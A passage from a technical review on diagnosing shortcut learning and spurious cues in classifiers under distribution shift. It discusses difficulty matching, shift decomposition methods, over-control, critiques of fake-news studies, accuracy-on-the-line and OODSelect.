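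The remaining gap would still not measure the shortcut alone. Many of the pictures labelled "truck" that produced confident errors actually showed cars, and Şimşek and colleagues see no way to separate wrong labels from spurious cues without looking at the images or knowing their context. Cues that point to several classes, such as a white background, tended to produce high confusion scores, so matching on those scores would hide them, just as matching on error rates does.

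### Human, model and content measures

Human ratings of difficulty can avoid circularity, because people are unlikely to share a classifier's accidental cues, but the ratings are a poor guide to which items are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties with school grade levels, expert ratings and several features of the text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, every correlation was weak. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, most were near zero or negative. Matching on human ratings can therefore leave a large difference in difficulty for models, and a researcher might mistake the resulting drop in score for shortcut learning.

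*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a related point about *measurement invariance*, the requirement that a test measure the same thing in every group that takes it. A test that meets this requirement among people may not meet it when language models take it. Similarly, a difficulty scale calibrated on people may not be valid for language models.

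A low correlation between human and model difficulty is also ambiguous. A puzzle may be hard for models because they are bad at counting, or a photograph may be hard because its background contradicts a cue. Recht and colleagues also replicated the CIFAR-10 test set, and the new images that were hardest for the models were not significantly harder for people. An earlier paper on that replica, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), reports that people could recognise even the images that most models got wrong. In the same paper, adding half of the new images to a network's training set barely raised its accuracy on the other half, from 84.9% to about 85.2%. This is only weak evidence against a difference between the sources, because the 1,010 extra images increased the training set by only about 2%, too little for a network to learn much from.

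Human measures of difficulty can also depend on the cue. Workers may be more likely to accept a typical picture of a cow, and typical pictures show cows on grass. Selection frequency would then rise with cue agreement, and some of the 8 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency could come from reliance on backgrounds. Their analysis doesn't test for this.

Content measures, such as the number of reasoning steps in a solution or the amount of clutter in an image, need neither raters nor models, but how well they predict difficulty varies by dataset. In Kordi and colleagues' comparison, the number of reasoning steps correlated with Rasch difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Answer length had the highest correlation of any measure on the second set, at 0.56, but its correlation on MMLU-Pro was −0.28. A content measure can also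 be the cue behind the shortcut. Length was the suspected cue in Haroon's Urdu news data, so matching on length as a sign of difficulty would have hidden the shortcut.

| Source of the difficulty score | How it treats items that contradict the cue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of models from the same training source | As hard, so matching hides the shortcut | Circular |
| Disagreement among models from the same training source | As easy, if all the models follow the cue | Mixes shortcuts with wrong labels |
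| Errors of models from other sources | Normally, unless those models share the cue | Their own sources may have other cues |
| Human ratings | Normally, unless people also prefer typical items | Weakly related to difficulty for models |
| Content features | Normally, unless the feature is the cue | Predicts difficulty unevenly |

The best starting point for estimating difficulty is probably the errors of models trained on neither source, because they can't have learned cues peculiar to the training source. For the spam filter, these could be filters trained on mail from several other organisations, with no legal footer in the mail. General-purpose language models are a convenient alternative for text, though they may also have learned cues that are common across the web. ISOT-trained models are unsuitable for estimating the difficulty of news articles, because they would probably make any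 real article that doesn't read like Reuters look hard.

Matching on more than one measure is useful. If a gap disappears when researchers match on errors from the training source's own models but remains when they match on errors from outside models, circularity is a likely reason. If it remains only when they match on human ratings, the ratings may be missing something that makes items hard for models, or they may be too noisy, as the first votes on ImageNet-V2 were. Researchers can check for noise by keeping some ratings out of the matching and using them to compare the matched sets. When Engstrom and colleagues did this with the original votes, the votes used for matching overstated the true selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

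## Differences in topic, length and other measurable features

Premise 4 of the argument is that the inputs differ in no other respect that affects the score. No two sources strictly meet this condition, because messages, articles or photographs from different places always differ in something, such as topic, length or date. But researchers can measure some of these features and work out how much of the gap in score is associated with them.

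Suppose 80% of the firm's messages are short and the spam filter gets 92% of the short ones and 78% of the long ones right. At the university, only 30% of messages are short, and the filter gets 90% of the short ones and 74% of the long ones right. The scores are then:

- firm: 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 78 = 89.2%
- university: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 74 = 78.8%
- university, with the firm's mix of lengths: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 74 = 86.8%

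Restoring the firm's mix recovers 8.0 of the 10.4 points. The other 2.4 points remain because the filter does slightly worse at the university on messages of either length. (Changing the mix before the accuracies would give 7.0 and 3.4 points, the same order dependence as in the ISOT decomposition.)

Either reweighting or matched sampling can produce the 86.8% from a sample of 1,000 university messages, of which 300 are short. Reweighting keeps them all, but counts each short message 2.67 times and each long one 0.29 times. Matched sampling keeps the 300 short messages and draws 75 of the 700 long ones at random. Reweighting wastes less data, since its score is roughly as precise as one from 457 unweighted messages, while the matched sample has only 375.

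The 8.0 points associated with length could still reflect a shortcut. The filter may do worse on long messages because they are harder, or because it treats length as a sign of spam. The remaining 2.4 points could come from any unmeasured difference. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that established corrections for language models can miss such differences because they handle only those that a model can capture from the text. The missing variable may be absent from the text, such as who the sender is, or present in the text but lost in the model's internal representation. The paper's remedy is to assume a plausible strength for the omitted variables and calculate the worst performance they could cause.

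### Many features at once

Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of message, and most kinds will have too few examples for a reliable accuracy estimate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem with a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which trains a second classifier to predict which source an example came from.

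The guesses supply the weights. Let p(x) and q(x) be how common an input x is in the training source and the other source. The method compares the sources on a *shared distribution*, which favours inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Nobody has a sample from this distribution, but reweighting either source approximates it. If the source classifier learned from equal numbers of items from each source, each item's weight is the probability the classifier gives to the source the item didn't come from. Items that could have come from either source count most, and items that obviously belong to one count for little.

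The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Score the model on the training source as usual.
2. Score it on the training source with the weights.
3. Score it on the other source with the weights.
4. Score it on the other source as usual.

The decomposition splits the drop in score into three terms. The first is the loss from moving to inputs that the sources share. It is large if the other source has more of the items that were already hard in the training source. The second is the difference in score between the two sources on the same distribution of inputs, so it reflects a change in P(y | x), the relation of label to input. The third is the loss from inputs that are common in the other source but rare or absent in the training source.

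For the spam filter, with length as the only feature, a short message has a 27% chance of coming from the university and a long one has a 78% chance. In the shared distribution, 58% of messages are short.

| Score | Value | Drop from the previous score |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 89.20% | – |
| Firm, weighted | 86.17% | 3.03 |
| University, weighted | 83.34% | 2.83 |
| University | 78.80% | 4.54 |

The first and third terms together give 7.6 points for the mix of lengths, which is between the 7.0 and 8.0 from the simpler calculations. Cai and colleagues' three terms always add up to the whole drop, but the size of each term depends on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues tried some other shared distributions and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

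In their main case study, they trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, then tested it on data from Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1 point on the middle one, so most of the drop came from a change in how people's recorded characteristics related to their employment.

Cai and colleagues knew the cause in this case because they had created it by withholding each person's level of education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, it reached 70% in Maryland. The middle term therefore reflected a missing feature, although its usual description, a change in P(y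 | x), could suggest that the two states had defined employment differently.

In a second case study, the training data came only from people aged 25 or under and the test data from the general population. The terms were 0.2, 0.0 and 17.2 points, so the method correctly attributed the drop to inputs absent from the training data. When the training data included all ages but had too many young people, the terms were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2. Most of this smaller drop was still in the third term, although the training data included older people. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third terms can be arbitrary and advise treating the two as similar in practice.

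### Why no term stands for a shortcut

Cai and colleagues designed the method to suggest repairs, and it is useful for that. A large first term suggests reweighting the training data, a large second term suggests adding features or labelling new data, and a large third term suggests collecting more of the unfamiliar inputs. The terms don't show which features the model uses, and choosing a repair this way doesn't require knowing that.

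The two invented models have the same 15-point gap, but only Model B has a shortcut. Suppose a researcher measures difficulty for Model A and cue agreement for Model B, then runs the decomposition on each.

| Term | Model A (difficulty measured) | Model B (cue agreement measured) | Either model (neither measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar items | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Changed relation of label to input | 0 | 0 | 15 |
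| Rare or new items | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 |

The last column covers the case where the measured features are unrelated to both difficulty and the cue, and have the same distribution in both sources. The middle term then accounts for the whole drop for every model.

The effect of Model B's shortcut can also appear entirely in the third term. In the training source, the cue disagrees with the label on 12.5% of items, so items that contradict it are familiar but hard. If the cue had agreed with every training label, there would be no such items to compare, and the whole effect would appear as poor performance on new inputs. The same would happen with the firm's legal footer if every genuine message carried it. A genuine message without a footer would then be a new kind of input. Collecting more of these messages based on the decomposition would be sensible, but their unfamiliarity would not rule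 out a shortcut.

An experiment with satellite images shows how much the terms depend on the features. Cai and colleagues took two networks that had learned to classify land use from images made before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. One network had ordinary training, and the other had extra training, by a method called DANN, to make its internal features look the same in both periods. The researchers used each network's own internal features as the input to the decomposition.

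| Term | Ordinary network | DANN network |
|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar items | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed relation of label to features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or new items | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN shrank the first and third terms, as designed, but the middle term grew by almost as much, so the total hardly changed. The large middle term means that the same DANN features went with different labels in the two periods. A change in the meaning of the land-use labels after 2013 can't explain this, because the images and labels were the same for both networks. A spurious cue could explain it, or DANN may have discarded information needed to tell the classes apart.

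The method applies only to scores that average a loss over items, such as accuracy, so it cannot decompose a drop in F1. It also compares only two sources at a time.

### Which feature is responsible

If 8 points of the drop are associated with differences in the inputs, comparing the average of each feature across the two sources does little to show which differences matter. With enough data, nearly every feature will show a difference, and many of those differences have no effect on the score.

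Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) add a second level to the decomposition in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. They first split the drop into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the relation between inputs and labels. They then measure how well a change in one feature alone would reproduce the pattern of gains and losses across groups of people. A feature's share is its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding it to every possible set of the other features. The calculation also gives confidence intervals, which matter because labelled data from the other source is often scarce.

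They applied this to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The model was trained on general patients, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. The average of almost every variable differed significantly between the two groups, but only two diagnoses accounted for a large share of the effect, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

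Many features of text are correlated. If one source has more sports reports and sports reports are short, the sources will differ in both topic and length, and an analyst may attribute a drop in score to the wrong one. Feng and colleagues simulated this situation with two features, where the first influenced the second and only the first had really changed. The existing methods they tested ranked the second feature higher. Their own method ranked the features correctly, partly because its assumption about which feature came first was true in the simulation. With real text, analysts may not know whether that assumption is true.

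In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use tests instead of estimates. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sizeable subgroup loses more than a chosen amount of accuracy, and then whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss. In one example, a readmission model was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 42% of the patients at the new hospital.

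The variable that SHIFT picked out most strongly, for both the inputs and their relation to the label, was the number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals' data systems had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a significant loss due to the inputs. The model had relied on a sensible feature, and part of the problem was that the same column held something else at the second hospital. Differences in file formats or text cleaning could cause the same problem in a language dataset, so they are worth ruling out before looking for a shortcut.

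Explanations for a drop in score are less stable than the hospital examples suggest. Two papers, which share several authors, study models trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska and then tested in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues report a fall from 84% to 66%, due mainly to a change in how the label relates to the input, with income as by far the most important variable. Singh and colleagues report a fall of 13.7 points and find that demographic variables, a group that excludes income, could explain the losses in subgroups. These findings don't contradict each other, because the samples and definitions differ, but the variable identified as responsible clearly depends on the method. In the second study, the share of people with public insurance also rose from 19.9% to 40.4%, so the change in label balance may have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

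For text, the researcher also has to turn each item into numbers. Singh and colleagues tested whether DistilBERT could recognise toxic comments on news sites, and its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women than on the rest. They used the model's internal representation of each comment as the input to SHIFT, which found a subgroup with a loss of more than 5 points due to the inputs (p < 0.01) and no evidence of a changed relation between input and label (p = 0.83).

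Comments in that subgroup were more often about politics, race and identity when they mentioned women. Singh and colleagues suggest that this difference in topic may explain the loss, and that the combination of subjects may compound biases the classifier had learned. The test result is consistent with both explanations, though the first could be a benign shift and the second would be a shortcut.

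### When the sources barely overlap

Reweighting changes how much existing items count, but it can't add missing ones. If the university had no short messages, no set of weights could make its mix of lengths match the firm's. If it had only a few, weights could match the mix, but the result would depend almost entirely on those few messages.

Suppose the source classifier gives 990 of 1,000 training items a 1% chance of coming from the other source and the remaining ten a 50% chance. Those ten items carry a third of the total weight, and the weighted score is only about as precise as one from 85 ordinary items. A source classifier that is nearly always right is therefore a bad sign for the comparison. Researchers should report its accuracy and the effective number of items behind each weighted score.

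ISOT and LIAR are an extreme case of a difference in length. Haroon counts about 400 words in an average ISOT article and about 18 in an average LIAR statement. Matching them on length would leave almost no texts to compare, and those left would be untypical of both collections.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is invalid when the sources don't overlap at all. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains that when some inputs occur in only one source, the usual measure of a change in P(y | x) is ill-defined, and researchers can't estimate it because the other source has no labels for those inputs. The paper proposes a different measure that they can estimate and uses it to derive a bound on the model's error. The bound can indicate that a model may do badly in a new source, but it doesn't identify the cue behind a particular drop.

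The usual solution is to compare only inputs that both sources share. This is reasonable as long as the conclusion is limited to those inputs. For example, in the employment study with training data from people aged 25 or under, the middle term of the decomposition was zero, which shows only that young people's characteristics predicted employment equally well in both datasets. The decomposition could not show whether the relation was different for older people, because the training data included none.

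### Matching away the suspected cue

If length is itself the suspected cue, adjusting for it can hide the shortcut. Statisticians call this *over-control*, which means adjusting for a variable that carries the effect under study.

Length can lower a score in two ways. Long messages may be harder to classify, in which case a source with more of them will have a lower score. Or the filter may have learned that long messages are spam, in which case the score depends on how length and label are related. Two kinds of matching distinguish these cases. Matching on length alone gives both sources the same share of long messages but leaves the relationship between length and label as it is in the other source. Matching on length *within each label* gives spam the same lengths in both sources, and does the same for genuine mail, which also restores the relationship that the filter learned.

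Suppose half the messages in each source are spam. At the firm, 90% of spam is long and 90% of genuine mail is short. At the university, 80% of both kinds are long, so length doesn't help predict the label. On the firm's mail, the filter correctly classifies 96% of short genuine messages and 92% of long spam. Its accuracy is 30 points lower when length suggests the wrong label, at 66% for short spam and 62% for long genuine messages. Its same-source score is therefore 91.0%. For some unrelated reason, it also scores 3 points lower at the university on every kind of message.

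| University messages | Cross-source score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | 74.8% | 16.2 |
| Matched on length | 76.0% | 15.0 |
| Matched on length within each label | 88.0% | 3.0 |

Matching on length removes only the 1.2 points due to the university's larger share of long messages. Matching on length within each label removes another 12.0 points. The difference between the two matched gaps estimates the effect of length as a cue. This estimate is exact here because agreement between length and label falls from 90% to 50%, and the score is 30 points lower when they disagree. A researcher who reported only the last row would conclude that the filter transfers well and would miss the main reason for the gap.

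The estimate is exact because the example leaves out the possibility that long genuine messages are hard even for a filter that ignores length. They may be mostly newsletters, for instance, which read like advertising. The university has more long genuine messages than the firm, so the 12 points would then include some ordinary difficulty. Matching within labels also matches any other feature correlated with length, so a shortcut based on newsletter formatting could produce the same three rows. The difference between the matched gaps is therefore better described as the effect of length and any features correlated with it.

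Length has the advantage that a program can count words exactly. Topic labels are usually another classifier's predictions, so matching data sources on topic introduces the same kind of bias from noisy matching variables that affected ImageNet-V2.

Over-control is harder to notice when the matching uses a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a passage. An embedding may record topic, length, tone and the presence of a legal footer. A source classifier trained on embeddings could therefore use the footer to tell the firm's mail from the university's. The weights would then also favour messages that match on the footer, and some of the footer's effect would be counted as "differences in the inputs". It is safer to match first on a short list of named features that excludes the suspected cue, then add the cue in a separate step.

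### Length in the Urdu fake-news study

A fake-news classifier trained on one Urdu collection, Ax-to-Grind, labeled almost every article in another, Notri-Fact, as fake. Haroon's July 2026 preprint attributes this failure to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average more than three times as many words as real ones.

The only experiment that altered length was the 50-word cap on Ax-to-Grind articles, which barely changed the same-source score. Haroon reads this as consistent with the length explanation because the first 50 words also contain useful information, but it is equally consistent with a model that never used length. Testing the capped model on Notri-Fact would have been informative, but the preprint doesn't report such a test. If the model's score had recovered there, length would be a likely cause of the drop. If the model had still labelled nearly everything fake, that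 would have been evidence against the length explanation but wouldn't have refuted it, because a cap removes only part of the cue. An article that reaches 50 words may still be more likely to be fake than one that stops at 30.

The averages may also exaggerate the difference in length between typical fake and real articles. Half of the Ax-to-Grind articles have at most 39 tokens (the word pieces that the model takes as input), while the longest 5% have at least 545. If most of the very long articles are fake, they could raise the average for fake news far above the length of a typical fake article. The median length for each class would show whether this is the case.

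The same figures imply that the two datasets overlap poorly in length. Ax-to-Grind articles average about 1.3 tokens per word, so a typical Notri-Fact article, at about 165 words, would have around 210 tokens. Ninety per cent of Ax-to-Grind articles have no more than 193 tokens, so the model had seen few articles of that length with either label. Its behaviour on them may partly reflect unfamiliarity as well as a rule about length.

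Haroon's other main argument is that the failure is worse in one direction. A model trained on Notri-Fact, where length does not predict the label, scored an F1 of 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind. This is suggestive, but Notri-Fact also covers a wider range of subjects, and a model trained on a broad collection may cope better with a narrow one than the reverse. The model's score was also 18 points below its same-source F1 of 0.954. Length could not have been a shortcut for that model, so some other difference between the collections must have caused the drop, and the same difference could have hurt the model trained on Ax-to-Grind.

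Two further pairs of datasets in the preprint weaken the case for length as an explanation. A classifier trained on WELFake, an English collection, failed just as badly on ISOT. Fake articles in WELFake are longer on average, at 893 words against 679, and Haroon suggests that this contributed. But the model read only the first 256 tokens of each article, and the average article of either class is longer than that, so truncation removed most of the difference in length. In the other pair, a model trained to detect irony in tweets labelled nearly every forum post the same way. Haroon again blames length, because the posts are several times longer than the tweets. But ironic tweets average 13.8 words and the others 13.7, so length could hardly have predicted the label in training, and premise 5 of the argument fails. The preprint also describes this experiment inconsistently, reporting in one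 passage that repeated runs all collapsed and in two others that a technical error prevented its completion.

The preprint's macro F1 of 0.005 is mistaken and is probably the F1 of the real class alone. The model called 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake and 38 real. An accuracy of 0.501 means that about 17 of the 38 were correct. F1 is then 0.667 for the fake class and 0.005 for the real class, so macro F1, their average, is about 0.34. The precision in the same row, 0.250, doesn't fit either, because it would require all 38 to be wrong. Near-constant predictions give the same F1 whatever causes them, which undercuts Haroon's argument that only a model with a single non-semantic rule could score so low.

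One possible cause of the drop is a misplaced classification threshold, as with Verma's DistilBERT on new ISOT topics. Haroon doesn't report ROC-AUC, so readers can't tell whether the Urdu model still ranked fake articles above real ones.

I still think length is a plausible cause of the lopsided predictions, since the classes in Ax-to-Grind differ greatly in length, and in the direction that would explain those predictions. Existing data could test this further without new training. About 2,000 Ax-to-Grind articles were held out from the same-source model, and they should include some long real articles and some short fake ones. If the model gets these right almost as often as the others, length can have played only a small part in its decisions on that collection. If it gets most of them wrong, the next step would be to check whether they are also unusual in topic or style.

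## When a shortcut leaves no gap

Premise 5 of the argument is that a certain cue predicts the label less well in the other source than in the training source. If this is false, a model can rely heavily on the cue and still score about the same on both sources.

### How large a gap to expect

Suppose that only cue agreement differs between the sources. Let a be the model's accuracy on items where the cue agrees with the label, d its accuracy where the cue disagrees, and c the cue agreement. The score is then a weighted average:

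score = c × a + (1 − c) × d = d + c × (a − d).

Since a and d are the same in both sources, subtracting the cross-source score from the same-source score leaves

gap = (a − d) × (c in the training source − c in the other source).

Model B, which relies on the cue, scores 95% where the cue agrees and 55% where it disagrees, a difference of 40 points. Its gap depends on which source researchers choose for the test:

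| Cue agreement, training source | Cue agreement, other source | Fall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 50% | 37.5 points | 15 points |
| 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points | 5 points |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | none | none |
| 87.5% | 95% | −7.5 points | −3 points |

A small gap therefore does not rule out shortcut learning. In the last row, Model B scores higher on the other source because the cue predicts the label better there.

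Coloured MNIST, the set of red and green digits, shows the same thing. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods kept high accuracy on sets where colour matched the label 90% or 80% of the time, but did badly on a set where that relationship was reversed. By the formula, a model that used only colour would score 10 points lower on the 80% set than on the 90% set, and 80 points lower on a set where colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

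Gaps measured on different pairs of sources also can't be used to rank models by how much they rely on a cue. A model with a 40-point difference between a and d has a gap of 5 points if cue agreement falls by 12.5 points. A model with a 10-point difference has a gap of 6 points if agreement falls by 60 points. The second model has a slightly larger gap but relies on the cue much less. Comparing models on the same pair of sources is safer, because agreement with any given cue falls by the same amount for all of them.

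Dividing the gap by the fall in agreement to correct for this gives a − d, but it also magnifies every other cause of the gap. If 3 points of the gap come from harder items, the estimate of a − d is 24 points too high when agreement falls by 12.5 points, and 8 points too high when it falls by 37.5. Even a correct value of a − d measures reliance only if the items that contradict the cue are otherwise as easy as the rest.

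When a model uses several cues whose effects add up, their contributions to the gap also add up. A cue that weakens in the other source can then offset one that strengthens, so a model that uses two shortcuts could have a gap of zero even if each cue's agreement differs between the sources.

### House style in the ISOT corpus

The ISOT fake-news corpus provides a real example. Verma tested on later articles as well as on new topics. Within the period that contains both real and fake articles, Verma trained the model on the earliest 70% and tested it on the latest 20%. F1 was 0.9774, against 0.9905 on the random split, but fakes were rarer among the later articles. With the random split's label balance restored, F1 was 0.9914, so the small drop came from the balance. Recall was the same as on the random split, and the false-positive rate was slightly lower, at about 0.4%.

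Verma's explanation is that publishers kept their house styles throughout 2016 and 2017. A rule that recognises the Reuters style of the real articles should therefore match the label about as often in later articles as in earlier ones, so by the formula it should leave almost no gap.

Verma did not measure the stability of house style separately, but there is other evidence that style affects these models' predictions. In a similar linear model, the words that count most towards "real" include "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of newswire reports. Those that count most towards "fake" include "video" and "featured image", which are typical of web pages.

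DistilBERT also lost almost nothing on the later articles, with an F1 of 0.9985 at the old balance. A detector that could judge truth would do well on them too, so the result can't distinguish it from a detector of house style. Researchers often recommend a split by date as more realistic than a random one, and it tests whether a model works on new events. But if the publishers stay the same, it can't show whether the model relies on a cue tied to the publisher.

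For the same reason, DistilBERT's validation scores did not show that its performance would drop sharply on new topics. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics averaged 0.9999 over five runs. Those articles came from the same pool as the training data, so any cue in that pool was about as reliable in them as in the training data.

### Accuracy on the line

Besides comparing two scores of one model, researchers compare many models by plotting each model's same-source accuracy against its cross-source accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the points often lie close to a rising line, so the models that do best on the training source also do best elsewhere. The pattern held across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training, on data including everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. It was weaker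 for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

If most models lie on one line, it makes sense to ask whether a particular model is above or below it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this distance *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = cross-source accuracy − β(same-source accuracy),

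where β is the cross-source accuracy that the line predicts. They fit the line to standard models after converting each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the relation is closer to straight on that scale.

Their example compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose that standard models lose 0.6 in log odds on the new source. The trend line for standard models then predicts 68.7% for the first model and 83.2% for the second. Effective robustness, the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy, is +6.3 points for the first model and −7.2 points for the second, although the second is more accurate on the new source.

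Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. For the 78 standard models, same-source accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the replica test set, almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 to two decimals). The main exceptions at high accuracy were some models trained on far more data, which scored 1 to 2 points above the line fitted to the standard models, much too little to close the gap. More data did not always help. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other 0.2 points below.

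Effective robustness removes some of the effect of difficulty, because harder items lower the whole line fitted to the standard models. It also removes the effect of any shortcut those models share. If they all rely on backgrounds about as much as their accuracy predicts, they will all have an effective robustness near zero. A score of zero therefore means only that a model transfers as well as standard models with the same accuracy.

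The comparison is also less clear when models were trained on data from different sources. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual score relies on a single same-source test set. ImageNet accuracy is a same-source score for a model trained on ImageNet but a cross-source score for one trained on YFCC, a different photo collection.

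### Benchmarks without the right shift

A model that gains accuracy by exploiting spurious cues may not do worse on another data source. That depends on how much less often the cues match the labels there. A rising line, where accuracy on both sources increases together, therefore doesn't necessarily show that the cues do little harm.

Suppose genuine features give the right answer on 75% of items in both sources, and the cue matches the label on 90% of items in the training source. Three models use the cue on none, half and all of the items, respectively, and use the genuine features on the rest.

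| Model follows the cue on | Same-source score | Cross-source score, cue agreement 85% | Cross-source score, cue agreement 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No items | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the items | 82.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| All items | 90% | 85% | 60% |

When the cue agrees with the label 85% of the time in the other source, the models form a rising line, even though the top model uses only the cue. At 60% agreement, the line slopes downwards. The direction changes at 75%, where the cue and the genuine features are equally accurate. Above 75%, following the cue raises the score in both sources.

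Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, reach a similar condition in a more general setting. A benchmark is a reliable test only if non-causal correlations with the label reverse in the other source or become sufficiently weak relative to noise. They also show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between accuracies on the two sources.

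In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to popular benchmarks for domain generalization, the study of how well models work on data from new sources. On many of these benchmarks, ordinary training often gives the highest cross-source accuracy, even though much of the field's work aims to improve on it. They attribute this to a lack of harmful shifts in spurious cues. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on such cues, and find that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line. For new benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that may break an old correlation.

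Good benchmark results could give false confidence. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

It is fair to call a benchmark "misspecified" if it is supposed to expose spurious cues and can't. But accuracy on the line doesn't show that the models tested on it rely on such a cue, because models with no shortcut would also form a rising line if they differed only in general skill. The benchmark may still help predict scores on similar sources, where the cue would presumably keep working.

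### Subsets on which better models do worse

A cue that agrees with most labels in a new source is still wrong for the remaining items. In the table's example with 85% agreement, 15 items in every 100 contradict the cue. A subset made up of those 15 and 30 of the others has 67% cue agreement, which is below the 75% at which the line changes direction. On these 45 items, the models that do best on the training source do worst. A subset could contain almost 60% of the new source and still have a falling line.

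Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such subsets without naming a cue in advance. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training source and measure their same-source accuracy.
2. Record which items from the other source each model gets right.
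3. Choose a subset size.
4. Search for the subset of that size on which same-source and cross-source accuracy have the lowest correlation across models.

There are too many possible subsets to check each one. The method therefore gives every item a weight between 0 and 1, gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, and penalises any departure from the chosen subset size. It uses 60% of the models for this search and another 20% to choose among the results. The reported correlations come from the remaining 20%, so they don't just reflect peculiarities of the models used in the search.

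Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried seven pairs of training and test sources, with 710 to 4,200 models for each. For each pair, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the correlation on a subset of the same size, made up of the items models most often got wrong.

| Task and other source | Largest subset | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest items |
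|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumours in tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS), new collection | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tumours in tissue images, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
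| Wildlife (Terra Incognita), new camera | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Objects (PACS), sketches | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The paper's main text gives −0.60 instead of −0.46 for the X-ray subset. Smaller subsets often have much stronger correlations, such as −0.99 for 10,000 X-rays.

The ordinary correlation can depend heavily on a few models with extreme scores, so the researchers also calculated rank correlations, which use only the order of the models. They report that their conclusions did not change. This holds for most rows, but the rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and for the sketches, so in those two cases there is little evidence that better models generally do worse on the largest subset.

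The size of a subset is also a poor guide to how many items cause the reversal. Correlation measures how closely the models' scores fit a line, however shallow its slope. If every model gets the same 80 of 100 selected items right and the better models do slightly worse on the other 20, the correlation can be −1. The 55,000 X-rays may likewise include many that all the models classify the same way.

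### Hard or mislabelled items

A search for failures will usually find some, and the selected items may just be hard or have wrong labels. Selection can also distort the relation between the two accuracies. Taori and colleagues give the example of ImageNet-A, a set of images that a network called ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, scores rise steeply with ImageNet accuracy. OODSelect partly guards against such problems by using separate models for the final result. In a stricter check, the search and the final test used different families of model design. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions.

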